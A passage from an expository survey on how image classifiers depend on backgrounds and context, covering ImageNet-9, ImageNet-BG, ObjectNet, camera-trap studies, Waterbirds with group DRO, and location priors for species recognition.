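A search for each image also gives each classifier a different test, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) instead looks for a single rule that pairs eight kinds of object one-to-one with eight kinds of background, such as trucks with the sea. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, then tested it on classifiers from the other half with new photographs. Their average accuracy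 was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

A difference of 6.6 points is much less dramatic than 87.5%, but it held for classifiers and photographs not used in the search. Most of it came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li also measured how much each background changed accuracy compared with plain grey, averaged over the 20 classifiers used in the search. For airplanes, a building lowered accuracy by 51 points and clouds by 4. For dogs, no background lowered it by more than about 2. An overall figure for "background dependence" therefore depends heavily on which objects the test includes.

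### Do better models depend less on backgrounds?

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have smaller background gaps. Among those trained on the nine classes, the gap was 22.0 points for AlexNet, the oldest and weakest, and 13.0 for VGG16, which did best on the original images. The better networks also tended to score higher on images that showed only a background, so they were better at using backgrounds even though they were less likely to be misled by them.

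This result depends partly on measuring the gap in percentage points. When the background came from a random class instead of the object's own, AlexNet's error rate rose from 23.8% to 45.8%, a factor of 1.9, and VGG16's rose from 9.0% to 22.0%, a factor of 2.4. For the five networks trained on ImageNet, the factor was between 1.3 and 1.6, with no clear trend. The more accurate networks made fewer additional errors, which is what matters to most users, but wrong backgrounds did not account for a smaller share of their errors.

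Later results don't show a steady improvement either. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that networks built on DINOv2, a model with more advanced pre-training, had larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own method, which was designed to ignore backgrounds, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points. Better general training alone does not seem to remove the dependence on backgrounds.

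### Why classifiers use backgrounds at all

Classifiers use backgrounds partly because backgrounds help predict the labels of training images, as grass does for cows. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) use "predictivity" to mean how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. They argue that predictivity can't be the whole explanation, because networks sometimes rely more on the less predictive of two features. The other factor is availability, or how easily a network can extract the feature from the image.

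To separate the two, they built artificial data with two features, a "core" one and a "shortcut" one, and set the predictivity and availability of each. When two features are correlated with the label, even the best possible classifier will make some use of both. The researchers therefore subtracted the reliance that the statistics justify:

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the best possible classifier's reliance on it.

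In one experiment, each image showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each carried information about the label. The researchers varied the availability of each colour by changing the size of the shapes. When both colours were equally predictive, a small convolutional network relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the difference in size was large enough, it did so even if that colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than objects do, so the same bias may explain why networks learn to use them.

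Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simplified case, a very wide network with one hidden layer and a common type of nonlinear unit. According to their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that grows with its predictivity. Suppose the object predicts the label 90% of the time, which gives μ = 1.28, and the background 85% of the time, which gives μ = 1.04. The network will then be more sensitive to the background if the background is more than about 1.2 times (1.28 / 1.04) as available as the object. A purely linear network has no such bias toward the more available feature. The derivation rests on several simplifications, so the exact threshold shouldn't be applied to real classifiers.

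The next experiment used Waterbirds, a collection of real photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. As the background became more predictive in training, networks came to rely on it more than the best possible classifier would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

Some reliance on backgrounds is statistically justified as long as the training data resemble the images in use. The extra reliance caused by availability is easier to call a fault, because it makes the classifier worse even on data like the training data.

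### New backgrounds and rated cut-outs: ImageNet-BG

ImageNet-9 has only nine classes, and its backgrounds come from the same photographs as its objects. Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, built a much larger test of 434,121 images, including unaltered ones. They took objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and placed them on either "real" backgrounds from separate collections of scenes and textures or "abstract" backgrounds of white, black or random noise.

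Some objects are easier to recognise than others after this treatment. A seat belt cut out of a car may be little more than a grey strip. The researchers therefore had people rate each class for qualities such as detail, size and distinctiveness, and gave it an overall mark from zero to four stars. They tested 13 models, from AlexNet to recent convolutional networks and transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of these models lost compared with the unaltered images.

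| | Accuracy on unaltered images (all classes) | Loss, abstract (all classes) | Loss, real (all classes) | Loss, abstract (four stars) | Loss, real (four stars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 20.2 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 22.4 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8% | 14.9 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 11.1 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 81.8% | 11.4 | 18.0 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 5.3 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

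ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, did best. Its main reported loss, 6.4 points on real backgrounds, appears to cover only classes with three or four stars. The transformer ViT-L was slightly more accurate than ResNet-152 on the unaltered images but lost more on real backgrounds, so here too higher accuracy did not always go with less dependence on the background.

The ratings have a large effect on the results. Averaged over all 13 models, accuracy on real backgrounds fell by 16.1 points for all classes and 11.3 for the four-star classes. The largest losses are mostly in classes with poor ratings. In two one-star classes, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on maypoles and from 73.7% to 0.4% on neck braces. Perhaps the models had relied on the dancers around the maypole, or nobody could recognise a bare pole as a maypole. If people can't recognise the cut-out either, the change has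 not preserved the label, and the error is weak evidence about the model. The four-star classes provide better evidence. For example, among a selection of models, accuracy on buckles fell from 83.3% to 31.5%.

Some classes became easier, which the average drop in accuracy does not show. Accuracy on hooks rose from 35.9% to 67.3% on abstract backgrounds and to 44.7% on real ones. An ordinary photograph of a hook probably shows other things that the classifier could label instead, and cutting out the hook removes them.

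ImageNet-BG compares unaltered images with pasted ones, so its accuracy drops include the effect of pasting, which ImageNet-9's background gap was designed to remove. The abstract backgrounds partly control for this effect, because they also involve pasting but contain no scene that could suggest another class. ConvNeXt-L scored 79.5% on abstract backgrounds and 75.3% on real ones, a difference of 4.2 points. But an object is easier to see against plain white than in a cluttered street, so this difference does not measure the effect of misleading context alone.

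### Swapping backgrounds as training data

The same editing can produce training images. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the label. It scored 71.5% on Mixed-Rand test images, compared with 53.6% for a network trained on the originals, and its background gap was practically zero. But it scored 73.2% on the original photographs, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on them. Backgrounds in those photographs help predict the label, and the Mixed-Rand network had learned to ignore them.

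Training on Mixed-Next shows why the new backgrounds must be chosen at random rather than just taken from the wrong class. A network trained on Mixed-Next scored 78.1% on Mixed-Next but only 48.5% on Mixed-Same. Shown only a background, it was right 8.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to treat a background from one class as evidence of an object from another.

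Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate the procedure in three steps:

1. A small network learns to mark which of the 16 by 16 patches of an image contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images for this purpose in a little over four hours.
2. A second network fills the hole that the object leaves in its background.
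3. During training, the program keeps pasting objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after rotating, resizing and moving them.

They measure success mainly by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of object and background, such as land birds on water, the classifier handles worst. In their harder version of Waterbirds, the training data contained no birds on the "wrong" background. Ordinary training reached 33.4% on this measure, and background swapping reached 92.2%. The best earlier method they tried reached 79.1%, even with exact outlines of every bird.

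Waterbirds is made of pasted birds, so training on pasted birds also prepares a network for the peculiarities of the test images. This is less of a problem for the other two collections in the paper, because an image generator produced each picture whole. On a new collection of four types of vehicle, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On Spawrious, a collection of dogs in various landscapes, the results ranged from no improvement in the easiest setting (from 89.1% to 88.9%) to a gain of 38 points in another (from 34.5% to 72.5%). None of the three collections consists of ordinary photographs.

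The method depends more on finding the object than on filling in the background. Replacing the second network with simple fillers, such as the average colour of the picture, lowered the score by only a few points. Marking too much of the picture as object did little harm, but marking too little did a lot. One likely reason is that pieces of the bird then stay in the background, and the program pastes other birds on top of them.

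Swapping backgrounds during training does not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *ForAug* (2025), which recombines objects and backgrounds from ImageNet, reports accuracy gains of up to 4.5 points on ImageNet. How a network is trained presumably determines whether it loses useful information about backgrounds or only stops depending on it.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, split a network's score for each label into contributions from different places in the picture. During training, they penalise the network for any contribution from outside the object, without altering the images. They report consistent improvements on several collections, including ImageNet-BG. Like swapping backgrounds, their method needs at least rough outlines of the objects, and both approaches rely on someone having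 already decided that the label belongs to the object.

### Vision-language models

Models that learn from pictures with captions also depend on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) applies ImageNet-9 to the part of such models that processes images. The researchers trained a simple classifier on that part's output for the original photographs, then tested it on the pasted ones. With two established training methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP, accuracy was 89.4% on Mixed-Same and fell to 77.3% and 78.4%, respectively, on Mixed-Rand. These drops of 12.1 and 11.1 points are only slightly smaller than those of the better networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes. The paper's new training method had higher accuracy and a smaller drop.

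Roder and Schweighofer tested complete models without any further training. On Waterbirds, CLIP, which matches images with captions, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, slightly below the 33.4% of an ordinary network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background. This may be partly due to the labels. CLIP chooses the class name that best fits the picture, and "waterbird" fits a picture of water fairly well whatever the bird. On Spawrious, which uses dog breeds whose names don't mention landscapes, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%.

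Qwen3-VL-Thinking reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when the researchers told it to ignore the background, and did much worse without this instruction. It followed the instruction only in part, as in the experiments that asked for shape or texture. People also define land birds and water birds by habitat, so some of the model's errors could be mistakes about the birds rather than effects of the background.

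### Are pasted images a fair test?

The main objection to these tests is that pasted pictures are unnatural. A classifier might fail because of a jagged edge, a strange scale or mismatched light, even if it doesn't rely on backgrounds. It might also succeed because a rim of the old background remains around the object. In Mixed-Rand, that rim would still indicate the correct class, making the gap look too small.

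The best defence against editing marks in ImageNet-9 is to compare pasted images with other pasted images, but the marks may not cancel completely. A fish cut out with a thin rim of blue looks natural on another stretch of water and odd on grass. The editing may therefore be more visible in Mixed-Rand than in Mixed-Same, which would account for part of the accuracy gap between them.

As a more direct control, Li pastes each object back onto its own background. A classifier stays in the test only if its number of correct answers on 800 such images is within eight of its number on the originals. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 classifiers passed. The check measures only the net change, so a classifier could pass even if pasting made some right answers wrong and equally many wrong answers right. It also can't detect the blue-rim problem, because an object pasted back onto its own background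 matches its surroundings. Li's main comparison is less vulnerable to that problem than a comparison with the originals would be, because the hardest assignment and the random ones use the same objects and backgrounds equally often and differ only in how they pair them.

*ObjectCompose* (2024) avoids pasting by keeping the object and having an image generator create a new background around it, guided by the object's outline and a text description. This should give more natural edges and light. But the generator has learned what usually surrounds such objects, and Xiao and colleagues avoided filling gaps with neural networks because of this concern.

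Even with better editing, testers would still have to choose which backgrounds to use. Backgrounds from random classes, textures and white noise are easy to produce, but no one has shown that they represent what a classifier will meet in use. In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen (2025) order backgrounds by how closely their meaning relates to the object, so that an analyst can see whether a model fails only on unlikely combinations or also on likely ones. For example, this would distinguish a model that misclassifies an airplane in front of an airport building from one that fails only when the background is white noise.

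## Objects photographed in unusual positions and rooms: ObjectNet

A tester can move the real object and take a new photograph, which avoids the marks left by pasting. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to do this in their own homes. ImageNet's photographs come from the web, where people post pictures they want to share, so its chairs usually stand upright where people expect chairs. The researchers decided that the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint should not affect the object's name. They justified this by appealing to human vision, which copes easily with such changes.

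The procedure had three main steps:

1. The worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten. For almost every class, the list described the objects only in words, because a sample picture might have steered workers towards typical specimens.
2. The worker's phone showed an animated block with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position.
3. The worker took the object to the assigned room, posed it, and lined it up with the block on the camera screen.

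The instructions specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. There are 600 possible combinations but only about 160 photographs per class, so a typical class covers at most a little over a quarter of the combinations.

Workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000 of them, in 313 classes. Many of the rejected photographs showed the object on a screen, and classifiers recognize objects in such pictures very easily. ImageNet also has 113 of the 313 classes, so researchers can test a classifier trained on ImageNet on those classes without further training.

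Barbu and colleagues tested six networks published between 2012 and 2018. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. ResNet-152 labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap showed no sign of narrowing. Seven people identified the objects in the pictures correctly about 95% of the time.

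### What is gained and lost without editing

These photographs have no pasting marks, and they include changes that are hard to produce by editing, such as showing the underside of a kettle. Because the instructions were random, the room carries little information about the object, much as in ImageNet-9's images with random backgrounds.

But ObjectNet has no matched pairs, such as two photographs of the same chair with only the room changed, so one cannot calculate a flip rate. The two collections behind the accuracy gap differ in much more than the three controlled factors, including the cameras, the lighting, the clutter and the objects themselves. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the same trade-off more generally, noting that synthetic data allow complete control, while real data are realistic but may vary in unintended ways.

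Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of room, rotation and viewpoint within ObjectNet. For each class, they ranked the options for each factor from ResNet-152's best to its worst, then averaged over the classes. The difference between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They conclude that the three factors explain much of the fall.

This procedure would find a difference even if the room had no effect, because one of four rooms will always come out best by chance. The shared classes average 164 photographs, or about 41 per room. If a classifier's true accuracy on a class is 29% in every room, the standard error for each room is

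√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071, or about 7 points.

The expected difference between the best and worst of four such results is about 2.06 standard errors, or almost 15 points. It is smaller for very hard classes (about 7 points at a true accuracy of 5%), so chance would not produce the full 15 points on average. Still, chance could account for most of the reported effect of rooms, and the researchers mention no correction for it. The room was also a weak control on the background, because the instructions did not specify where in the room to put the object or how much clutter to leave around it.

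Their other argument comes from a one-time experiment in which they trained on ObjectNet. If the unfamiliar look of phone pictures were to blame, a few examples should have fixed most of the problem. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152 on the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, to 45% with 16, and to only 50% with 64. On eleven other collections, eight photographs per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. This is decent evidence that ObjectNet is hard for reasons beyond the look of its pictures, but the experiment can't show whether retraining the whole network would have helped more.

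The drop of 40 to 45 points is also not an estimate of how much worse a classifier will do in someone's home, because the researchers asked for rotations spread over a whole sphere, whereas most chairs in homes are upright.

### Running the classifier on the object alone

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, suspected a simpler cause for part of the drop in accuracy. ObjectNet photographs often show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier that names the table under the teapot is marked wrong. Networks trained on ImageNet had also learned mostly from pictures with one prominent object.

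Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 classes shared with ImageNet and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the original paper. Cropping thus removed roughly a quarter to a third of the original drop in accuracy, leaving a drop of 25 to 35 points.

The recovery could be larger. With Borji's own code, the networks gained 20 to 30 points when he replaced whole photographs with boxes. But his results on whole photographs were lower than the original ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over several altered copies of each picture. He estimates that adding even 30 points to the original results would leave a gap of at least 15 points. The ImageNet accuracies in the comparison still come from whole photographs, and cropping those as well would probably raise them a little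 and widen the remaining gap.

Cropping removes the surroundings, removes rival objects that the classifier might name, and makes the target larger, so the recovered points can't be attributed to the background alone. ImageNet-9's background gap, unlike Borji's crop, isolates whether the scene suggests the wrong class. Any of the three changes could be responsible for the rise in accuracy on bananas from 26.9% to 70.3%.

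Another of Borji's experiments suggests that the background inside an object's bounding box matters less than the background outside it. He trained and tested separate networks on three versions of pictures from ten classes of MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Accuracy was 66.9% on whole pictures, 78.0% on pictures cropped to the box, and 80.3% on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. Cropping to the box gained 11 points, while removing the remaining background gained about two more, or seven of the 300 test pictures.

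Inside the box, ObjectNet images still contain the controlled rotations and viewpoints, but also unusual specimens, dim light and hands covering the object. Some labels are wrong. Borji also found many objects that people could recognise only after careful inspection, and a pet food container that they could identify only by reading its packaging. He points out that the 95% human score does not settle how recognisable the objects are, because listing the objects in a scene is a different task from naming one isolated object. So for some of these pictures, the change in position may not have preserved the label in practice.

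### Do edited images predict results on new photographs?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether tests with edited images could stand in for tests with new photographs, which are expensive. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They call a change in the data natural if the test uses unmodified images, as ObjectNet does, and synthetic if the images were altered to test robustness.

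Their main methodological point is that better classifiers tend to do better on every test. Suppose model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a new test, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the new test, but it has lost 14 points and A only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better on the new test than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the original test.

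To find the expected accuracy, they used 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness. They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), fitted a straight line that predicts the new score from the original one, and converted the prediction back to an accuracy. If this gave 68% for A and 80% for B (invented numbers), A would have an effective robustness of 7 points and B of −4.

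A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the new test. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the new test when the method is applied. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

For standard models, accuracy on the ImageNet photographs of the shared classes predicted ObjectNet accuracy well, with a linear fit giving an r² of 0.95. Network designs had improved greatly since 2012, but they handled unusual positions and rooms no better than their higher ImageNet accuracy predicted.

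The researchers then compared robustness to natural changes with robustness to synthetic ones, including 38 corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Among models outside the standard group, robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The other natural tests gave similar results. A high correlation was hard to get because most of these models had little effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but either way, corrupted photographs are a poor substitute for new ones.

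Results on some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, correlated more strongly with results on new collections than the average across all corruptions did. But training on brightness changes did not give models substantial effective robustness on those collections. The study did not include swapped backgrounds, so it does not directly show whether results on ImageNet-9 predict results on ObjectNet.

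The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, although the gains were small. In the examples they give, extra data raised effective robustness by one or two points, and a network trained on 300 million images showed no gain. They judged that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gaps.

Two papers from 2025 judge edited images more favourably. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* concludes that they are, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a very strong correlation between average performance on synthetic corruptions and performance on ACDC, a collection of real road scenes in bad weather and at night. The two analyses are largely the same, down to the wording, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The models they test also label every pixel instead of classifying the whole image. Performance on synthetic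 brightness or fog alone correlated only weakly with performance on the real scenes, although snow correlated strongly.

The newer papers disagree with Taori and colleagues less than it appears, because they correlate raw performance, which should be high on both tests for good models and low on both for bad ones. That correlation is useful for choosing between models to use in bad weather. It does not show that a model that has become more stable under edits, with the same ordinary accuracy, will do better on new photographs.

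There is also some evidence that training on edited images can help. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses generated images that shift gradually away from the originals. It reports that a ResNet-50 trained further on an equal mix of these images and ImageNet photographs improved on shifted real photographs, without a significant decline on ImageNet. It also reports that the ranking of models can change with the size of the shift.

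### ObjectNet scores in 2025 and 2026

The gap that seemed hard to close in 2019 has largely disappeared for the best vision-language models. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares models that, like CLIP, label a picture by matching it to category names. The table shows some of the results, with sizes given as the number of parameters in the part of the model that processes images.

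| | Size | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
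| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| CoCa, an older model | 1.0 billion | 86.3% | 82.7% | not given |

The largest models score higher on the shared ObjectNet classes than on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that ObjectNet is easier. The ImageNet score covers 1,000 categories, including many similar animals, while on ObjectNet the models may have had only 113 names to choose from, which would make the task easier. A fair comparison would use ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes, as the 2019 paper did. Still, the rise from 29% to 88% is far too large for the length of the list alone to explain.

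CoCa has the highest ImageNet score in the table but scores more than five points below the two largest models on ObjectNet. Among these models, ImageNet accuracy predicts ObjectNet accuracy less well than it did among the standard models of 2020. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar case. One model scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 80.5% on ObjectNet, while a SigLIP 2 model of the same size class scored less than one point higher on ImageNet but almost four points higher on ObjectNet.

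Part of the improvement came from edited training images. Bolya and colleagues kept the training collection fixed but added heavy random cropping, changes to brightness and saturation, and mirror images. This raised accuracy by 2.4 points on ObjectNet, compared with an average of 0.7 points across six tests, including ObjectNet. The gain is modest, but it goes against the earlier finding that such edits hardly help on new photographs.

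ObjectNet is still used to test models under unfamiliar conditions, for instance in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). The leading models for matching pictures to names have not changed much. *IronViT* (2026) found that Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 were still the strongest on average, though it compared them on ImageNet and four of its variants, not on ObjectNet.

Scores for chat-style models are harder to interpret. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o on photographs from 625 ImageNet classes. It scored 70.9% when it could answer freely and 76.4% when it chose from a list of all 1,000 names, with answers outside the list mapped to the nearest name. Corrected labels raised the second figure to 82.4%. These differences are larger than most gaps between the leading models on ObjectNet, which also has label problems.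 Kisel and colleagues also found that 38% of the ImageNet photographs they relabelled needed more than one label, so ImageNet has the problem of rival objects too.

### Had the models seen the test before?

Barbu and colleagues anticipated that test photographs might end up in training data, so their licence forbids training on ObjectNet. They also put a red border, one pixel wide, around every picture so that people can recognise it in a training collection. Testers must remove the border before using the picture. The border only helps people detect a leak after it has happened, and only if the collection is open to inspection and the border has survived.

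Training data may also contain different pictures of the same kind as ObjectNet's. Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned images, which may well include many household objects photographed from odd angles in untidy rooms.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP did well on sketches and other artistic renditions largely because its training data contained such pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that older robustness tests in general have the same problem. Scores are approaching their ceiling, but it is unclear whether models have become better at handling unfamiliar images or were trained on the same distortions that the tests use. The researchers built six new distortions intended to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, and current models, including Gemini and GPT-4o, had considerable difficulty with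 them.

Neither paper shows that the high ObjectNet scores are due to ObjectNet photographs, or similar ones, in the training data. Exact copies would make the score worthless, since the model could have memorised the answers. A model that has learned from similar photographs, such as other people's pictures of upside-down chairs, may be just what a user needs for recognising things at home. But ObjectNet would no longer be an out-of-distribution test for that model, and the score would be little evidence of how it handles a change that its training data do not cover.

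## Animals outside their usual habitat: when the background is evidence

ObjectNet's random instructions made the room nearly useless as a clue to the object. But wild animals aren't distributed at random, so a camera's location helps predict which animals will pass it.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with three photographs of cows and the five most confident labels a commercial recognition service gave each. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third cow, also by the sea, they included "mammal" but not "cow".

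Three pictures prove little, so the researchers turned to camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when a sensor detects heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses when to take one. Biologists may put out hundreds of cameras for one study, and would like to train a classifier on pictures from a few and use it on the rest. Because of this planned use, the label should not depend on which camera took the picture, and a coyote should be labeled "coyote" at every camera.

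### Familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They stayed within one region so that the species and plants would be much the same at every location. They used ten locations for training, nine others, chosen at random, only for testing, and one more to help decide when to stop training. At the ten training locations, they trained the network on pictures from even days and tested it on pictures from odd days, because splitting at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and animals.

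The table shows the share of pictures that each network mislabelled. One network received whole pictures, and the other received only the area inside a box around the animal.

| | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points | 2.2 |
| Box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points | 2.4 |

Cropping roughly halved the difference in error rate between new and familiar cameras, measured in percentage points, but slightly raised the ratio. Beery and colleagues stress that the gap remains. Cropping would still leave a biologist with about 214 fewer errors to correct in 1,000 pictures from new cameras.

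The background accounts for only part of the remaining gap. A box still contains some background, but locations also differ in lighting, camera angle and type of flash. The familiar locations may be unusually easy too, since the same individual animal could pass the same camera on both an even day and an odd one.

The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations, so Beery and colleagues doubt that it explains the gap. But the mix differed from one location to the next. If one camera mostly photographs bobcats, a network can learn to associate a particular boulder with bobcats, which helps only at that camera. A link between bobcats and rocky ground in general might still hold at the next camera, so some background evidence transfers to new locations much better than the rest.

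More pictures from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy on boxes from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though the researchers expected that far more than ten would narrow the gap.

Performance dropped less at new locations for detecting animals than for identifying them. On a standard measure of detection, a network trained to draw boxes around animals scored about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. The difference almost disappeared when the network could use the most confident result from each short burst of pictures.

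Later tests covered greater distances. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tests classifiers in a new region with some different species. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 pictures, along with pictures from the African savanna, to study shifts between regions. Over such distances, habitat affects which species are plausible answers, so ignoring it completely is harder to justify.

### Waterbirds

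Moving to a new camera changes many things at once. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to control the link between animal and background. They cut birds out along hand-made outlines and pasted them onto ocean, lake or forest scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as water birds, and all other species count as land birds. In the training pictures, 95% of each type appear on the matching background.

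| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

Half of the test pictures of each type show land and half show water, so there are enough unusual pictures to measure accuracy on them. Besides worst-group accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy that weights the four groups by their shares of the training pictures.

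A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average can be this high because rare groups have little weight in it. Water birds on land make up 56 of 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%, so an error rate of 40% on them would add only about half a point to the average error. The average is the relevant figure for a user whose birds are in their expected habitat 95% of the time, while worst-group accuracy is more relevant to someone monitoring gulls at an inland rubbish tip.

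The network had labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 water birds on land. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), a philosophical essay on invariance in machine learning, describes how a network can do this by learning a simple pattern that covers most examples, such as "water means water bird", and memorising the exceptions one by one. Memorising one picture of a duck in a forest doesn't help the network classify a new one.

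Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all pictures. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on the training pictures in group g).

This alone was not enough, because a network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss on any group of them. They also had to make memorising harder, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

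| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

A program that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The network given ordinary training with early stopping scored close to this, at 93.8% and 6.7%. With group DRO, the average was about the same, but worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%.

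Group DRO requires a group label for each training picture. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the groups come from prior knowledge of the misleading correlation, so they had decided that the background was the problem before training began.

The method also needs training pictures of animals outside their usual habitat. The harder version of Waterbirds that Roder and Schweighofer used leaves out the 240 birds on the "wrong" background, which are 5% of the training pictures. Leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training, from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO, and from 90.7% to 15.1% for a method that retrains only the network's last layer on balanced groups. This is to be expected, because without those pictures the bird and the background predict the label equally well, as shape and position do in the pictures of stars and moons.

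Images can still vary within each of the four named groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare groups of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. A high score on "water birds on land" may therefore depend on which species of water bird the test includes.

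### Why a naturalist asks where you saw it

Waterbirds treats the background as a distraction, but habitat helps field naturalists identify animals. The European toad and the spiny toad look alike and tend to live in different parts of Europe, so location may distinguish them when a picture can't. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019) use this example in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* to argue that classifiers should take location into account.

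They trained one network to recognise species from pictures and another to estimate, from latitude, longitude and date, how likely each species is at that place and time. For each species they multiplied the two results:

P(species | picture, place) is proportional to P(species | picture) × P(species | place).

This is correct if all species are equally common overall and if picture and place are independent once the species is known. The table shows the share of pictures labeled correctly.

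| | Picture alone | With location |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 (8,142 species) | 60.2% | 72.7% |
| iNaturalist 2017 (5,089 species) | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| 100 everyday categories | 50.2% | 50.7% |

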